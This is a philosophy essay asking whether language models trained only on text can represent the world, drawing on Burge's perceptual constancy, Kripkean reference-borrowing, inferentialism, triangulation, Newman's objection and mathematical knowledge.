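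Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't show that a text-only model meets the constancy criterion. An ant finds its way home using a running total whose function is to carry information about its route. This total passes Williams's tests, since the ant responds to it and gets home only if the total matches the route. Function theorists can therefore say that the ant represents the direction of its nest, while Burge says that it merely registers the direction. A language model shown to have a state with the function of tracking capitals would be in the same position as the ant, so Burge could still deny that it represents them.

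In one respect, the model has a better claim than the ant to represent the world. Burge looks for explanations that have to mention accuracy. We can describe the ant's success without mentioning it, because the ant either reaches the nest or doesn't. But if a model's task is to state capitals correctly, an explanation of its success would at least have to mention the truth of its answers. A follower of Burge would reply that this truth belongs to English sentences, which have their meanings because people use them to talk about the world. To count the model's internal state as accurate too, we would need reason to think it has a meaning of its own and does more than help produce sentences that are true as we understand them.

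## Could a model inherit representation from the people who wrote its training text?

English sentences get their meaning from the people who use them, and most of us learned our words from those people. No one alive has met Aristotle, yet many people have beliefs about him because earlier speakers passed on his name. If people can be connected to Aristotle through other speakers, a text-only model might be connected to him, or to Warsaw, in the same way.

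### How people borrow reference

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued against the view, once held by many philosophers, that a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. On that view, "Aristotle" might refer to Aristotle because the speaker thinks of him as the teacher of Alexander the Great. Kripke objected that speakers often have no description that fits.

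*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) gives a similar example. Luke knows of the mathematician Peano only from one sentence he has read, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved this. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only description he has fits Gödel.

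According to Kripke, names travel along chains of communication. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* divides this account into two parts. First, someone fixes what a name refers to by naming a thing in front of them or describing it. Then other people pick up the name and use it for the same thing. The last person in the chain may not remember who they heard it from.

People also rely on experts. Hilary Putnam pointed out that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so that person's word "beech" still refers to beeches. They use the word for whatever tree the experts use it for, which philosophers call deference.

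In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) extended this point from words to beliefs. In his example, a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh also has many other beliefs about arthritis, such as that stiff joints are a symptom and that his wrists and fingers hurt more than his ankles. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. He understands arthritis only partly, but he can still have beliefs about it because he relies on other people to understand the rest.

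Given this difference between words and beliefs, a language model's words might refer to Peano even if the model has no state that is about him.

### Ants, Luke and a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out Luke's sentence. Luke's text message is about Peano, but the tracks aren't. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, so his knowledge can't explain the difference. They conclude that the difference comes from Luke's membership of a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If a model trained on the sentence that Luke read and then produced it, we should ask whether the model belongs to that community too. They think it looks much more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have proved that it belongs.

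This is a good reply to the argument from underdetermination behind the octopus story. In the mirror-image world, where "left" means right, people write the same texts as we do, but the texts have a different history. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, a word's history can fix what it refers to even if the user has no access to that history. A model trained on our texts could therefore use "left" to mean left, even though it couldn't work out from the texts which world it was in.

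Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also apply Kripke's theory to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They argue that someone can use "zebra" to talk about zebras by belonging to a chain of communication that began with zebras, and that a network's calculations with the word don't determine what the word is about. Mandelkern and Linzen read them as saying that the standard theories must drop some assumptions that suit only human beings before they can be applied to AI. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves think the theories may work for models without that change.

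They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that shows him text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send sensible messages, such as a request to be let out and a claim about Peano. They suggest that most people would say the second message refers to Peano.

But Izzy is a poor substitute for a text-only model. He has to see the screen, so he perceives something. He is also human, so we assume he is thinking when he asks to be let out and only have to decide what his thoughts are about, whereas we can't assume that a model has any thoughts.

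### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

In Kripke's theory, a person borrows a name's reference only if they intend to use the name for the same thing as the speaker they heard it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the name no longer refers to the emperor when they use it for the pet. Koch reports Mallory's objection that a chatbot doesn't meet this condition because it doesn't repeat names intentionally.

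Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if an intention is necessary, it can't be very demanding. Children use names successfully before they can say anything coherent about reference, so at most they have an implicit intention to go along with other speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models could have such an intention.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that reference depends on factors outside the speaker's mind, but argues that it also depends on the speaker's intentions. A person can intend to refer to something without knowing its nature or what makes the word refer to it, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that he could refer without an intention. The paper concludes that models lack the intentions they need and that deference can't replace them. Its abstract adds that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from what models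 write.

Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He thinks the purpose of intending to use a name as others do is to keep its use continuous. People form this intention when they learn a name, and after that they only need to avoid forming a different one. He argues that training keeps a model's use of names continuous without such an intention, because it makes the model use words as the writers of its training text did.

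Koch's argument has drawn criticism from two directions:

- Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls the argument needlessly controversial. He points out that people can describe a beach ball in front of them as red, while a model without perception cannot, so the two don't use words in the same way. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, answers that on Kripke's theory speakers never had to be able to recognise the things they name.
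- *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's outputs are links in human chains of communication at all, and traces their meaning to the intentions of the model's designers.

Koch's answer to Green is convincing, since Luke couldn't recognise Peano either. But continuity is a very weak condition for reference. A photocopier keeps names attached to their old uses more reliably than any person does, because it can't reuse "Napoleon" as a name for an aardvark. If continuity is enough, the words on a photocopy refer too. Koch can accept this, because his conclusion is about the words models produce, not what models think. For the same reason, his argument can't show that a model represents anything.

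### The library comparison

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine this problem in detail. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's proposal that language models are a cultural technology that passes on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do. A library holds many true sentences about Napoleon but has no beliefs about him.

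They distinguish basic reference from derivative reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic reference to the poet because the biographer has beliefs and intentions. In a printed copy of the biography, the word refers derivatively because its history leads back to what the biographer wrote. The same would be true of a copy made by accident when a loose page blew into a broken photocopier.

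Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald use simpler programs to show that new sentences can also have derivative meaning. A program that prints words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would refer or have a meaning, but the string would be a fluke and not a real sentence. A second program might take that sentence from a book and replace the name, printing "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

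Language models rarely write sentences like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail", which are grammatical but make no sense. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models write intelligible text because their training text was intelligible, and that this is enough to give new sentences derivative meaning. If they are right, a model could write a new and true sentence about Napoleon without thinking about him.

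They also found a case that is harder to explain this way. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no one had used it for him before, so the training text can't have supplied the link.

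Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the link between the name and Robespierre could come from the people who built or tuned the model, wrote the prompt or read the answer, and they find problems with each suggestion. They think the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well, so this explanation would be evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions.

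A defender of the library view could also reply that Kripke's theory allows a description to fix what a name refers to. The description of "Marion Starlight" consists of ordinary words with derivative meanings, which together pick out Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that someone still has to decide that the name stands for whoever fits the description. But interpretationism is also much more lenient than Burge's standard. John McCarthy's early version allows us to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, though he thought this was not very useful. Burge would require evidence that the model's behaviour cannot be explained without referring to the accuracy of its states.

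### What the hearer has to understand

Only a library's readers, not the library itself, gain beliefs from its books. Burge's work on testimony describes what the reader or hearer contributes. In *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, Graham divides the process into two steps. The hearer first understands that someone has asserted something, and then comes to believe what they asserted. Burge thinks we are entitled to rely on both steps without first proving that they are reliable.

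In one of Graham's examples, Steve tells Rachel that housecats are smaller than koalas, and she believes him. Her belief has some support of its own, because people who understand and accept what others say usually form true beliefs. But whether she *knows* this also depends on Steve's grounds, which are his experiences of cats and koalas, even though she doesn't acquire those experiences herself.

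The content also passes from speaker to hearer. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* quotes Burge's 1993 description of this process as one that "introduces no subject matter" and only maintains what was already there. Burge compared it to the kind of memory that holds the early steps of a long proof. He later changed his mind about perceiving the words, but that doesn't affect this point.

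This looks promising for a text-only model. If Steve's sentence already has a subject matter, the model doesn't have to find one. Burge also thinks some sentences are easier than others to understand without context. A hearer has to see what the speaker is pointing at to understand "That is brand new", but needs only to have mastered the concepts to understand "Cats are smaller than elephants". Similarly, a model that can't tell which table Ana is describing might still understand that cups are smaller than plates.

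But if a hearer must have mastered the concepts of cup and plate, they must already be able to represent cups and plates. Memory can't preserve a belief that someone never formed, and testimony can't pass on content to something that can't take it in. Burge's account explains how Rachel, who already represents many things, comes to represent one more, so it presupposes the ability we are looking for in the model.

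Children also start out without this understanding and get it partly by hearing people talk, but they see and touch things while people talk about them. If a text-only model comes to understand words, it must do so through training on text, and we would still need to explain how that training produces understanding, even though the writers understood what they wrote.

The arthritis case raises the same difficulty. The patient accepts his doctor's correction, which is good evidence that he defers to other people. Chatbots accept corrections too, but their training text contains many conversations in which one person corrects another, so a model could have learned to continue such conversations in the usual way. By Burge's standard, the model's behaviour is evidence of a belief about arthritis only if this simpler explanation fails.

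### Thinking about Obama without senses

Chalmers asks what would follow if something that can already think received words the way a language model does. He starts with his pure thinker, which has no senses, and adds language to make a "pure thinker/talker". It receives words in some digital form rather than hearing or seeing them.

The talker could receive sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", start to use the name, and so think about Obama himself, much as we can think about a stranger we've read about in a newspaper. It could also pick up the word *water*. In Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a different substance, XYZ, fills the lakes and looks just like water. If two physically identical talkers received the same tokens, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, Chalmers thinks the one on Earth would be thinking about H2O and the other about XYZ.

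Language also gives the talker a limited substitute for pointing. If someone who can see a stranger says "That person is hungry", the talker can reply "OK, that person" and think about the same stranger. In the same way, when Ana says "that cup", it could think about the cup she means. This would also help it single out the cup in Strawson's doubled universe, because Ana's words came from only one of the two regions.

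Language would do less to remove the pure thinker's other limits. Chalmers thinks the talker could use "red" knowledgeably, by deferring to people who see colours or by knowing how red relates to other colours, but would still lack the understanding that comes from seeing it. If the same is true of spatial concepts, the talker would lack the understanding that comes from perception even for a sentence about a cup being left of a plate.

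If such a talker is possible, a system can represent Obama without any perception of its own, so the own-perception requirement is false. But Chalmers starts with a being that already thinks and asks what language would add. He says explicitly that he is not claiming language models are such talkers. The example suggests that a thinker can inherit a connection to particular things, but not that a system can inherit the ability to think.

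### Is understanding speech a way of perceiving?

On Ruth Millikan's view, a text-only model could satisfy even the own-perception requirement. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), she argues that understanding speech is a way of perceiving what the speech is about. We can recognise rain by how it looks through a window, how it sounds on a roof, or the sound of someone saying "It's raining". She holds that the hearer need not first reason about the speaker's mind, just as someone who hears rain on the roof need not first reason about the roof.

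Millikan accepts that speech usually doesn't tell us where things are in relation to us. She compares it with television, where a viewer can watch a flood without knowing which direction it is in. She also thinks that having a concept of something is largely being able to recognise it again in different ways, and that some people can do this only through language. If she is right, a model that recognised rain in both "It's raining" and "Il pleut" would have at least a start on the concept of rain.

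Her view fits part of the constancy criterion. Speakers can report the same rain in many voices, accents and wordings, so the hearer has to separate what they report from how they report it, much as vision separates the shade of a wall from the light falling on it.

Other parts of Burge's account are hard to reconcile with Millikan's view. Tomorrow's eclipse can't cause an accurate perception today, but people understand a forecast of it as easily as "It's raining". Millikan could answer that only some sentences let us perceive their subject matter. Recessions are a bigger problem for her. Someone who hears on the radio that a recession has begun would, on her view, be perceiving it, whereas Burge says that we can represent recessions only with concepts. He also requires processing that is specific to particular attributes, such as lightness, but the rules of English work the same way for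 rain, recessions and prime numbers.

Burge says that perceiving an utterance triggers our understanding of it, so he treats perception and understanding as separate abilities. He uses "perception" for a kind of state that he thinks vision science has discovered, so his disagreement with Millikan is about more than the word. There is no comparable evidence that understanding speech belongs to this kind. Until there is, Millikan's view gives followers of Burge no reason to say that a text-only model perceives the weather.

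### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth provide evidence of what language can pass on. They can't touch, smell or taste colours, so they have to learn about them from other people.

*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. They can also make causal inferences about colours. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, another review, finds that the conceptual knowledge of congenitally blind people strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for things that sighted people usually learn about by sight.

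In a 2021 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what blind and sighted adults know about the colours of objects. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely than two cars to be the same colour, and they explained this in similar ways. They also made similar inferences about invented objects. The blind participants had therefore learned through language why objects have the colours they do, and had learned this better than the colours of particular objects.

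Sight still affects some judgements. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, studied the common judgement that red is heavier than yellow. Early blind people with no experience of colour also made this judgement, but to a lesser extent than sighted people. Language may pass on part of the association and vision the rest, although the difference between the groups doesn't show what vision adds.

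This evidence supports Chalmers's claim that someone can think about red through structure and deference. It also fits the finding that patterns in word use partly match the similarities between colours. If every concept had to rest on perception through the matching sense, blind people would have no beliefs about colour, which is very hard to accept.

However, blind people do perceive the world. A blind person can hold a banana and learn that the surface they feel also has a colour. They hear the people who teach them about colours, and they know what it is for an object's properties to stay the same while their experience of it changes. A text-only model has no perception of objects to which it could add colour. The evidence therefore shows how much a perceiver can inherit about a sense they lack, but it is of little use for judging a system with no senses.

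### Which requirement could inheritance meet?

Leaving aside Millikan's view, inheritance can satisfy only the shared-perception requirement, because it connects the model to other people's perception. A library also satisfies this requirement, but a model responds to its text in ways that a library doesn't. It may also have states that training selected for carrying information about capitals or coconuts, as function theorists argue. If such states represent, the history of the words could help determine which city or fruit they are about.

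History can't give representation to a state that has none, just as it can't give beliefs to a photocopier. Anyone who thinks a text-only model represents the world must therefore find something in the model that amounts to understanding, and the model can't inherit this from the people who wrote its training text.

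## Could a network of inferences supply objectivity without perception?

On one account, people understand a word when they can reason with it. Someone who understands "left of" can infer from "The cup is left of the plate" that the plate is right of the cup. Human writing contains many inferences like this, and a text-only model might learn them without perceiving anything. But these inferences would give the model objectivity only if some of its states were accurate or inaccurate about things that don't depend on what anyone says or thinks.

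### Meaning as a place in a network

According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's links to other concepts fix its content, either wholly or in part. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this theory to answer the octopus argument, which they think assumes that reference determines meaning. One of their examples is the postage stamp, which could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, so we can't have learned the concept by looking at everything it covers. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards became a new way to pay, people knew straight away that they could use them to buy stamps.

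Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn the roles of concepts from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as a physicist can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They conclude that we can't tell what a model means from its training data or architecture, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. They don't claim that models capture human concepts perfectly, and they treat reference as one part of a concept's role that matters for only some concepts.

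The stamp example shows that we can explain one concept through others, but not that we can explain every concept this way. People who understand "stamp" through "letter" and "payment" have usually handled letters and money. Logical words support the theory better. Piantadosi and Hill point out that a symbol means "and" only if it combines with "true" and "false" in the right way, and it is hard to see what else it would need to mean "and".

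Chalmers sketches a two-tier theory that allows for this difference. First-tier contents, such as those of colour and space, come largely from acquaintance with experience. Second-tier contents, such as those of logic, mathematics and causation, are structural and come largely from the roles concepts play in a thinker's reasoning. A pure thinker would have the second tier but very little of the first.

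Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that it could.

### Answering for what one says

In Robert Brandom's version of the theory, sentences get their content from a practice in which speakers make commitments and hold one another to them. When Ana asserts that the cup is left of the plate, she commits herself to what follows from that claim. Her listeners keep track of her commitments and of whether she is entitled to them. If she then says that the cup is right of the plate, she has to withdraw one of her claims or explain how both can be true.

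Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to language models. They treat the ratings used in preference tuning as a kind of sanction, which makes some of a model's sentences correct and others incorrect. They defend a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, on which the model and the people who use and rate it establish truth together, because people control everything the model learns from. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to say the same.

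Other recent work denies that models take part in the practice at all:

- *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes taking part in norms from being used by people who do. It argues that making commitments and being held responsible require a conscious agent. It also reports the opposing view of Gubelmann, who thinks that preference tuning does bring models into some norm-governed practices.
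- *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models produce candidate moves in the game of giving reasons, and that people decide whether those moves count.
- Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applies Brandom's standard to one short answer from Claude, asking whether its explanation gives a reason or only resembles one.

Even if a model did take part, this would not be enough for objectivity on the consensus theory. If every rater believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, "Sydney is the capital" would be true for the model. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that Brandom rejects accounts that lose the difference between what people do and what is correct. They hope to preserve that difference by separating how a practice looks to its members from how it looks from outside. But that would at most explain how members can treat a rule as binding, not how the whole community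 could be wrong about which city is the capital.

Perception gives people a way to check their shared opinions. In *Perception and Inference*, Breed (2020) works in Brandom's tradition but argues against him that an adequate account of meaning in natural languages must give perception a role. On Breed's view, perceiving something warrants us in applying concepts and entitles us to make claims. When Ana looks at her table, she becomes entitled to say where the cup is without inferring it. A text-only model could at best become entitled to make the same claim by relying on her report.

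### Strawson's world of sounds

An older tradition ties objectivity to thinkers' general abilities. Peter Strawson thought that to refer to particular things, we must be able to re-identify them, which means recognising them as the same things we met before. This requires some idea of things that continue to exist while we aren't perceiving them.

In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson asked whether a being that could only hear would have this idea. Sounds differ in pitch, loudness and timbre, but in his imagined world they have no location. If a melody stops and a similar one begins later, the listener has no basis for saying whether the first continued unheard. Strawson therefore added a master sound that never stops but slowly changes in pitch. The melody can be heard only while the master sound is near a certain pitch. When the master sound moves away and later returns, the melody has reached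 the point it would have reached if it had kept playing. This gives the listener some reason to think it did keep playing, because the pitch of the master sound serves as a substitute for place.

Strawson's being can hear, so his example tests whether objectivity requires space, not whether it requires perception. But text can have a similar structure. Suppose a news feed covers several football matches and labels each report with the name of the stadium. It gives the score at one stadium as 1–0, moves on to the others, and returns to the first when the score is 3–1. A reader can infer that three goals were scored there while the feed covered the other matches. A model that reliably made such inferences would be treating the match as something that continues between reports.

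Arai and Tsugawa describe a simpler form of re-identification within text. They found that in the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one part of BERT links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig". This connects the words to each other but not to a pig. The football case requires more, since the model has to work out events that no report mentions, but the feed could still be fictional. Re-identification can separate a thing from the sentences that mention it without showing that the thing exists outside the text.

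### Davidson's triangle

Donald Davidson believed that thought requires a second creature. Suppose Ana and Ben both turn when a cup falls, and each notices the other turning. Taken alone, Ana's reaction could be to the cup, to the sound in the air or to the vibration in her ear. But Ben's reaction has its own chain of causes, which meets Ana's at the cup. Davidson called this triangulation. According to the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he held that without such shared reactions, thought and speech would have "no content at all".

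This makes it harder for a text-only model to represent the world. When the model chats with Ana about the cup, it reacts only to her words, so the cup affects the model only through Ana. They react separately only to the text they both receive. If triangulation fixes content, the model's states would be about that text.

In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson uses a different argument of Davidson's to reach a more favourable conclusion. Beatrice Fazi had proposed that a language model builds its own self-contained world. Davidson doubted that we can make sense of such separate worlds, and Denson concludes that a model's words are about the world we all share. But he sets aside the question of whether the model represents that world.

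### How far does Burge's criticism reach?

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Burge's objection that Strawson and Davidson ask too much of perceivers. On Burge's reading, Strawson requires a thinker to represent general principles for counting a body as the same over time, and Davidson requires a concept of objectivity and beliefs about beliefs. Burge replies that many animals perceive objects without any such principles or concepts, through automatic processes in their visual systems. The reviewer finds this devastating as a criticism of theories of perception, but thinks Burge misreads Davidson, who described triangulation as coming before language.

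Burge's criticism shows that these general abilities are not necessary for perception, but it doesn't rule out that they could be sufficient for objectivity in a system without perception. The reviewer adds that Strawson's and Davidson's requirements are probably excessive even for reference in language. That is also a claim about what is necessary, so it leaves open whether these abilities could be sufficient.

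Burge's other work suggests two arguments that inference isn't sufficient for objectivity. The first comes from his treatment of the ant, where he argues that calculation can't give spatial significance to inputs that have none. This can't hold for all processing, because on Burge's own account the visual system gets from registering light to representing surfaces. He has to say that constancies make the difference. An inferential network might do something similar with sentences written from different seats around a table, so the argument doesn't rule out a text-only model getting from registering tokens to representing the table.

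The second argument is better, and it uses two of Burge's examples. The man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is physically the same in both communities, so he has the same dispositions to reason, but Burge judges that his concepts differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reverse case, in which someone has the ordinary concept of a sofa but suspects that sofas are really religious objects and that sitting on them is a mistake. His inferences are very different from other people's, yet he can argue with them about sofas. So a person's concepts and the inferences he is disposed to make can each change without the other.

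The sofa case also shows why this matters for objectivity. If a person's inferences completely fixed what "sofa" meant for him, he could hardly be wrong about what sofas are, because a strange theory of sofas would give him a new concept rather than a false belief about the things everyone else calls sofas.

This is a strong argument against the view that the inferences inside one system fully determine all of its concepts. But it doesn't show that perception has to supply what is missing, because the two arthritis cases differ in how other people use a word. Brandom could welcome the example, since he locates inferential roles in a community. Piantadosi and Hill could accept it too, because they allow reference to be part of some roles. Chalmers could reply that similar examples are hard to construct for structural concepts like *cause*. If he is right, a text-only model might still represent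 the structure of the world.

### Newman's four things

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection that threatens even this modest claim. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, a form of what philosophers call structural realism. Suppose a system's entire description of some part of the world is that there are four things connected by a relation R in a chain, with no other connections:

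1 → 2 → 3 → 4

We might have in mind Lille, Paris, Lyon and Marseille, with R meaning "is the next of these cities to the north of". But consider a spoon, last Tuesday, the number nine and Napoleon's hat. In logic, any list of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so we can define one as follows:

S = {(spoon, Tuesday), (Tuesday, nine), (nine, hat)}

S forms the same chain, so the description is true of these four things too. Four things give 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations. Exactly 24 of these relations form such a chain, one for each order of the four things. These 24 exist whatever the four things are, so we learn only how many things there are from the description.

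Adding more relations to the description doesn't help, because we can make up a suitable list of pairs for each one. *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013) explains that we can copy any mathematical structure onto the world as long as the world contains enough things. This is also why structural correspondence is so easy to achieve. A theory of light with many connected laws would be as easy to satisfy as the chain, unless something restricts which relations count.

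Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell's claim. On the first, we know only that there are some relations with a certain pattern, which amounts to knowing how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between things, though not which things they are. This second kind of knowledge is informative. For example, if the relation has to be "sends more light than", the claim that four surfaces form a sequence from brightest to dimmest can be false, because two of them might send the same amount. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also holds that structural knowledge is informative, and suggests that it may be the most anyone can hope for. If he is right, a text-only model would share this limit with physicists, but something would still have to determine which relations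 the model's structure was about.

### What could tie the structure down?

One reply to Newman is to restrict the description to natural relations, which reflect real similarities or figure in laws of nature. Being north of something may qualify, but the list connecting a spoon to last Tuesday doesn't. This reply can apply to a text-only model, because whether a relation is natural doesn't depend on what the model has learned. But the restriction has to be part of what determines content. Adding the word "natural" to the model's network would not be enough, since we could reinterpret that word along with all the others.

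Even then, many natural relations form chains. Four stones could be ordered by weight or by temperature, and four words by how often people use them. A richer network would rule out many of these alternatives, but it would not distinguish our world from its mirror image. Relations among words are a particular problem because they are close to the model's inputs and may match its structure better than anything outside the text.

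Another reply adds causal terms to the description. R then has to be the relation that causes some pattern in the system's inputs, which rules out the spoon and the hat. Chalmers's pure thinker could describe the world this way. But if *cause* gets its content only from its role in the network, we could reinterpret it too. It would be better for actual causes to fix the content directly. A text-only model has such causes, since Ana's table affected her sentence and her sentence affected the model. But her intentions and her typing are also part of this causal chain, so something has to single out the table.

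The remaining reply is to add an outside anchor, something whose identity is fixed independently of the network. Anchoring a single relation can fix more of the network than anchoring a single object. If we fix the first item in the chain as Lille, any three other things can still fill the remaining places, in any of six orders. If we fix R as "is the next to the north of" among the four French cities, that determines which city goes in every place.

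For Burge, perception supplies both kinds of anchor. When Ana looks at her table, her perception picks out the cup and the plate and represents one as left of the other. She doesn't need a description that only those two things satisfy, so Newman's objection doesn't apply to her. This gives a follower of Burge good reason to think that inference alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that only perception can supply an anchor.

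A text-only model has two other candidates:

- **Its own tokens.** The model responds directly to the order of the tokens it receives, so this relation could be an anchor. But by Burge's standard the model may only be registering the order, and the relation holds among words rather than cups.
- **Words with an established meaning.** If the model's use of "north" inherits its reference from English speakers, that would fix a relation in the world. But this helps the model's internal states only if they already represent something.

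The first candidate could extend beyond the text if the model treated its tokens as evidence of what caused them. Suppose several people describe Ana's table, and the model then learns that one of them always mixes up left and right. It should swap left and right in that person's report, keep the others as they are and work out where the cup is. If it did this reliably with unfamiliar arrangements and new kinds of mistake, we would have some reason to think its internal state was about the common source of the reports. A follower of Burge could still ask whether patterns in the text explained the result just as well.

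## Do beliefs about mathematics and code need perception?

Ana's table affects what people write about it, so we can ask whether a model's state is about the table or only about the writing. We can't apply the constancy criterion to numbers, because numbers don't affect anything. The number seven reflects no light and gives off no smell, so it is never the distal cause of a stimulus, and a system has no changing stimulation from it to correct for.

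The closest thing to a changing stimulus is notation. A system might respond in the same way to "7", "VII", "seven" and a row of seven strokes. But these signs differ because people invented several ways of writing numbers, whereas a plate looks different depending on where we stand. A system could treat the signs alike just by learning that they are interchangeable, as someone might from a bilingual word list.

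A follower of Burge could say that the threshold covers only empirical representation, so a system might think about numbers without ever perceiving anything. They could instead say that mathematical thought depends on earlier perceptual thought, or that a system that only rearranges formulas doesn't represent anything, however good its mathematics looks.

### Does the threshold cover numbers?

Burge's definition of de re thought leaves room for thoughts about numbers, which suggests that the threshold should be limited to empirical representation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has also argued that fully understanding reasoning commits a person to the existence of infinitely many mathematical entities. No one perceives these entities, so he can't think that every belief has to be about something perceptible.

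A problem raised by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf gives another reason to limit the threshold. *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers* (Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels, 2022) describes it as the problem of how we can know anything about numbers if they are abstract. In Hartry Field's version, the problem is to explain the match between our mathematical beliefs and the mathematical facts. The problem is just as hard for a mathematician with excellent eyesight as for a text-only model. Anyone who says that the model can't represent seven because seven has never affected it would have to say the same about people.

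However, limiting the threshold only removes an objection to the claim that a system without perception can have beliefs about mathematics. It removes the same objection for a pocket calculator, and few people think a calculator has beliefs about the number seven.

### Fingers, eggs and large numbers

The view that mathematical thought depends on perception is most plausible for small numbers. Soames (2023) suggests that the number three is the property of being three in number, which some things have together. A child who has memorised the number words can pair them off with the fingers someone is holding up and conclude that there are three. Penelope Maddy gave a similar example in which a man opens an egg carton and sees three eggs. In her view, he perceives a set.

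If Soames or Maddy is right, Benacerraf's problem is easier to solve, because we can perceive things that have a number even though we receive no signals from the number itself. There might even be perceptual constancy for small numbers. Three eggs can look like three whether they are close together or spread out, even though the light reaching the eye is different.

But we don't learn about most numbers this way. No one learned that 52⁴ is 7,311,616 by looking at that many objects. Soames treats zero as a property that doesn't apply to anything, so no one could have learned it from an example. For such numbers, we rely on rules for continuing the number sequence and calculating with it. Even the child's method pairs one series with another, and it would work just as well for the words in a sentence. So the fact that children start with fingers doesn't show that every thinker has to start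 with something it perceives.

Barsalou and Jesse Prinz extend concept empiricism even to people's mathematical concepts. Chalmers replies that few researchers have accepted this view, and cites a critique by Edouard Machery. He adds that the evidence on mathematics strongly favours non-sensory representations. He also points out that Aristotle and Aquinas believed angels could think without the senses, though humans could not. Even if people did represent numbers in sensory form, it would not follow that every possible thinker must.

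Geometry is harder, and Chalmers hesitates to extend his claims about arithmetic to all of mathematics because geometry may involve spatial thinking. A system without senses could still do geometry with coordinates. It could check that the point (3, 4) lies on the circle

x² + y² = 25

because 9 + 16 = 25. Whether it would be thinking about a circle, or only about pairs of numbers that satisfy an equation, depends on how much of our concept of a circle comes from seeing and drawing circles. Arithmetic therefore gives better support than geometry to the view that some thought needs no perception.

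### What perception does in a proof

Burge's work on mathematical knowledge mostly concerns what entitles us to our beliefs. As Graham explains, Burge calls an entitlement a priori if its force doesn't come from sense experience. Someone who understands simple arithmetic can know a priori that 5 + 7 = 12, but has to look at a car to know that it needs washing. Counting objects, for example, can also give a person empirical support for a sum.

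People usually read or hear mathematics before they believe it. Christensen and Kornblith (1997), in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, quote Burge's view that it is "probably necessary that one perceive symbolic expressions to accept logical axioms". Burge added that perceiving the expressions is not part of our justification for accepting the axioms. Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, describes perception's role here as triggering. Reading a proof helps someone find a reason to believe the theorem, but that reason doesn't depend on their having seen the page.

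Christensen and Kornblith illustrate the difference with hallucinations. If someone understands a proof of Pythagoras's theorem and then finds out she hallucinated the diagram, she still has her reason to believe the theorem. But if Ben finds out he hallucinated Mary telling him about a stop sign, he loses his reason to believe the sign is there.

This shows that our grounds for a mathematical belief need not include perception. As with testimony, it leaves open whether a being without perception could have the belief at all.

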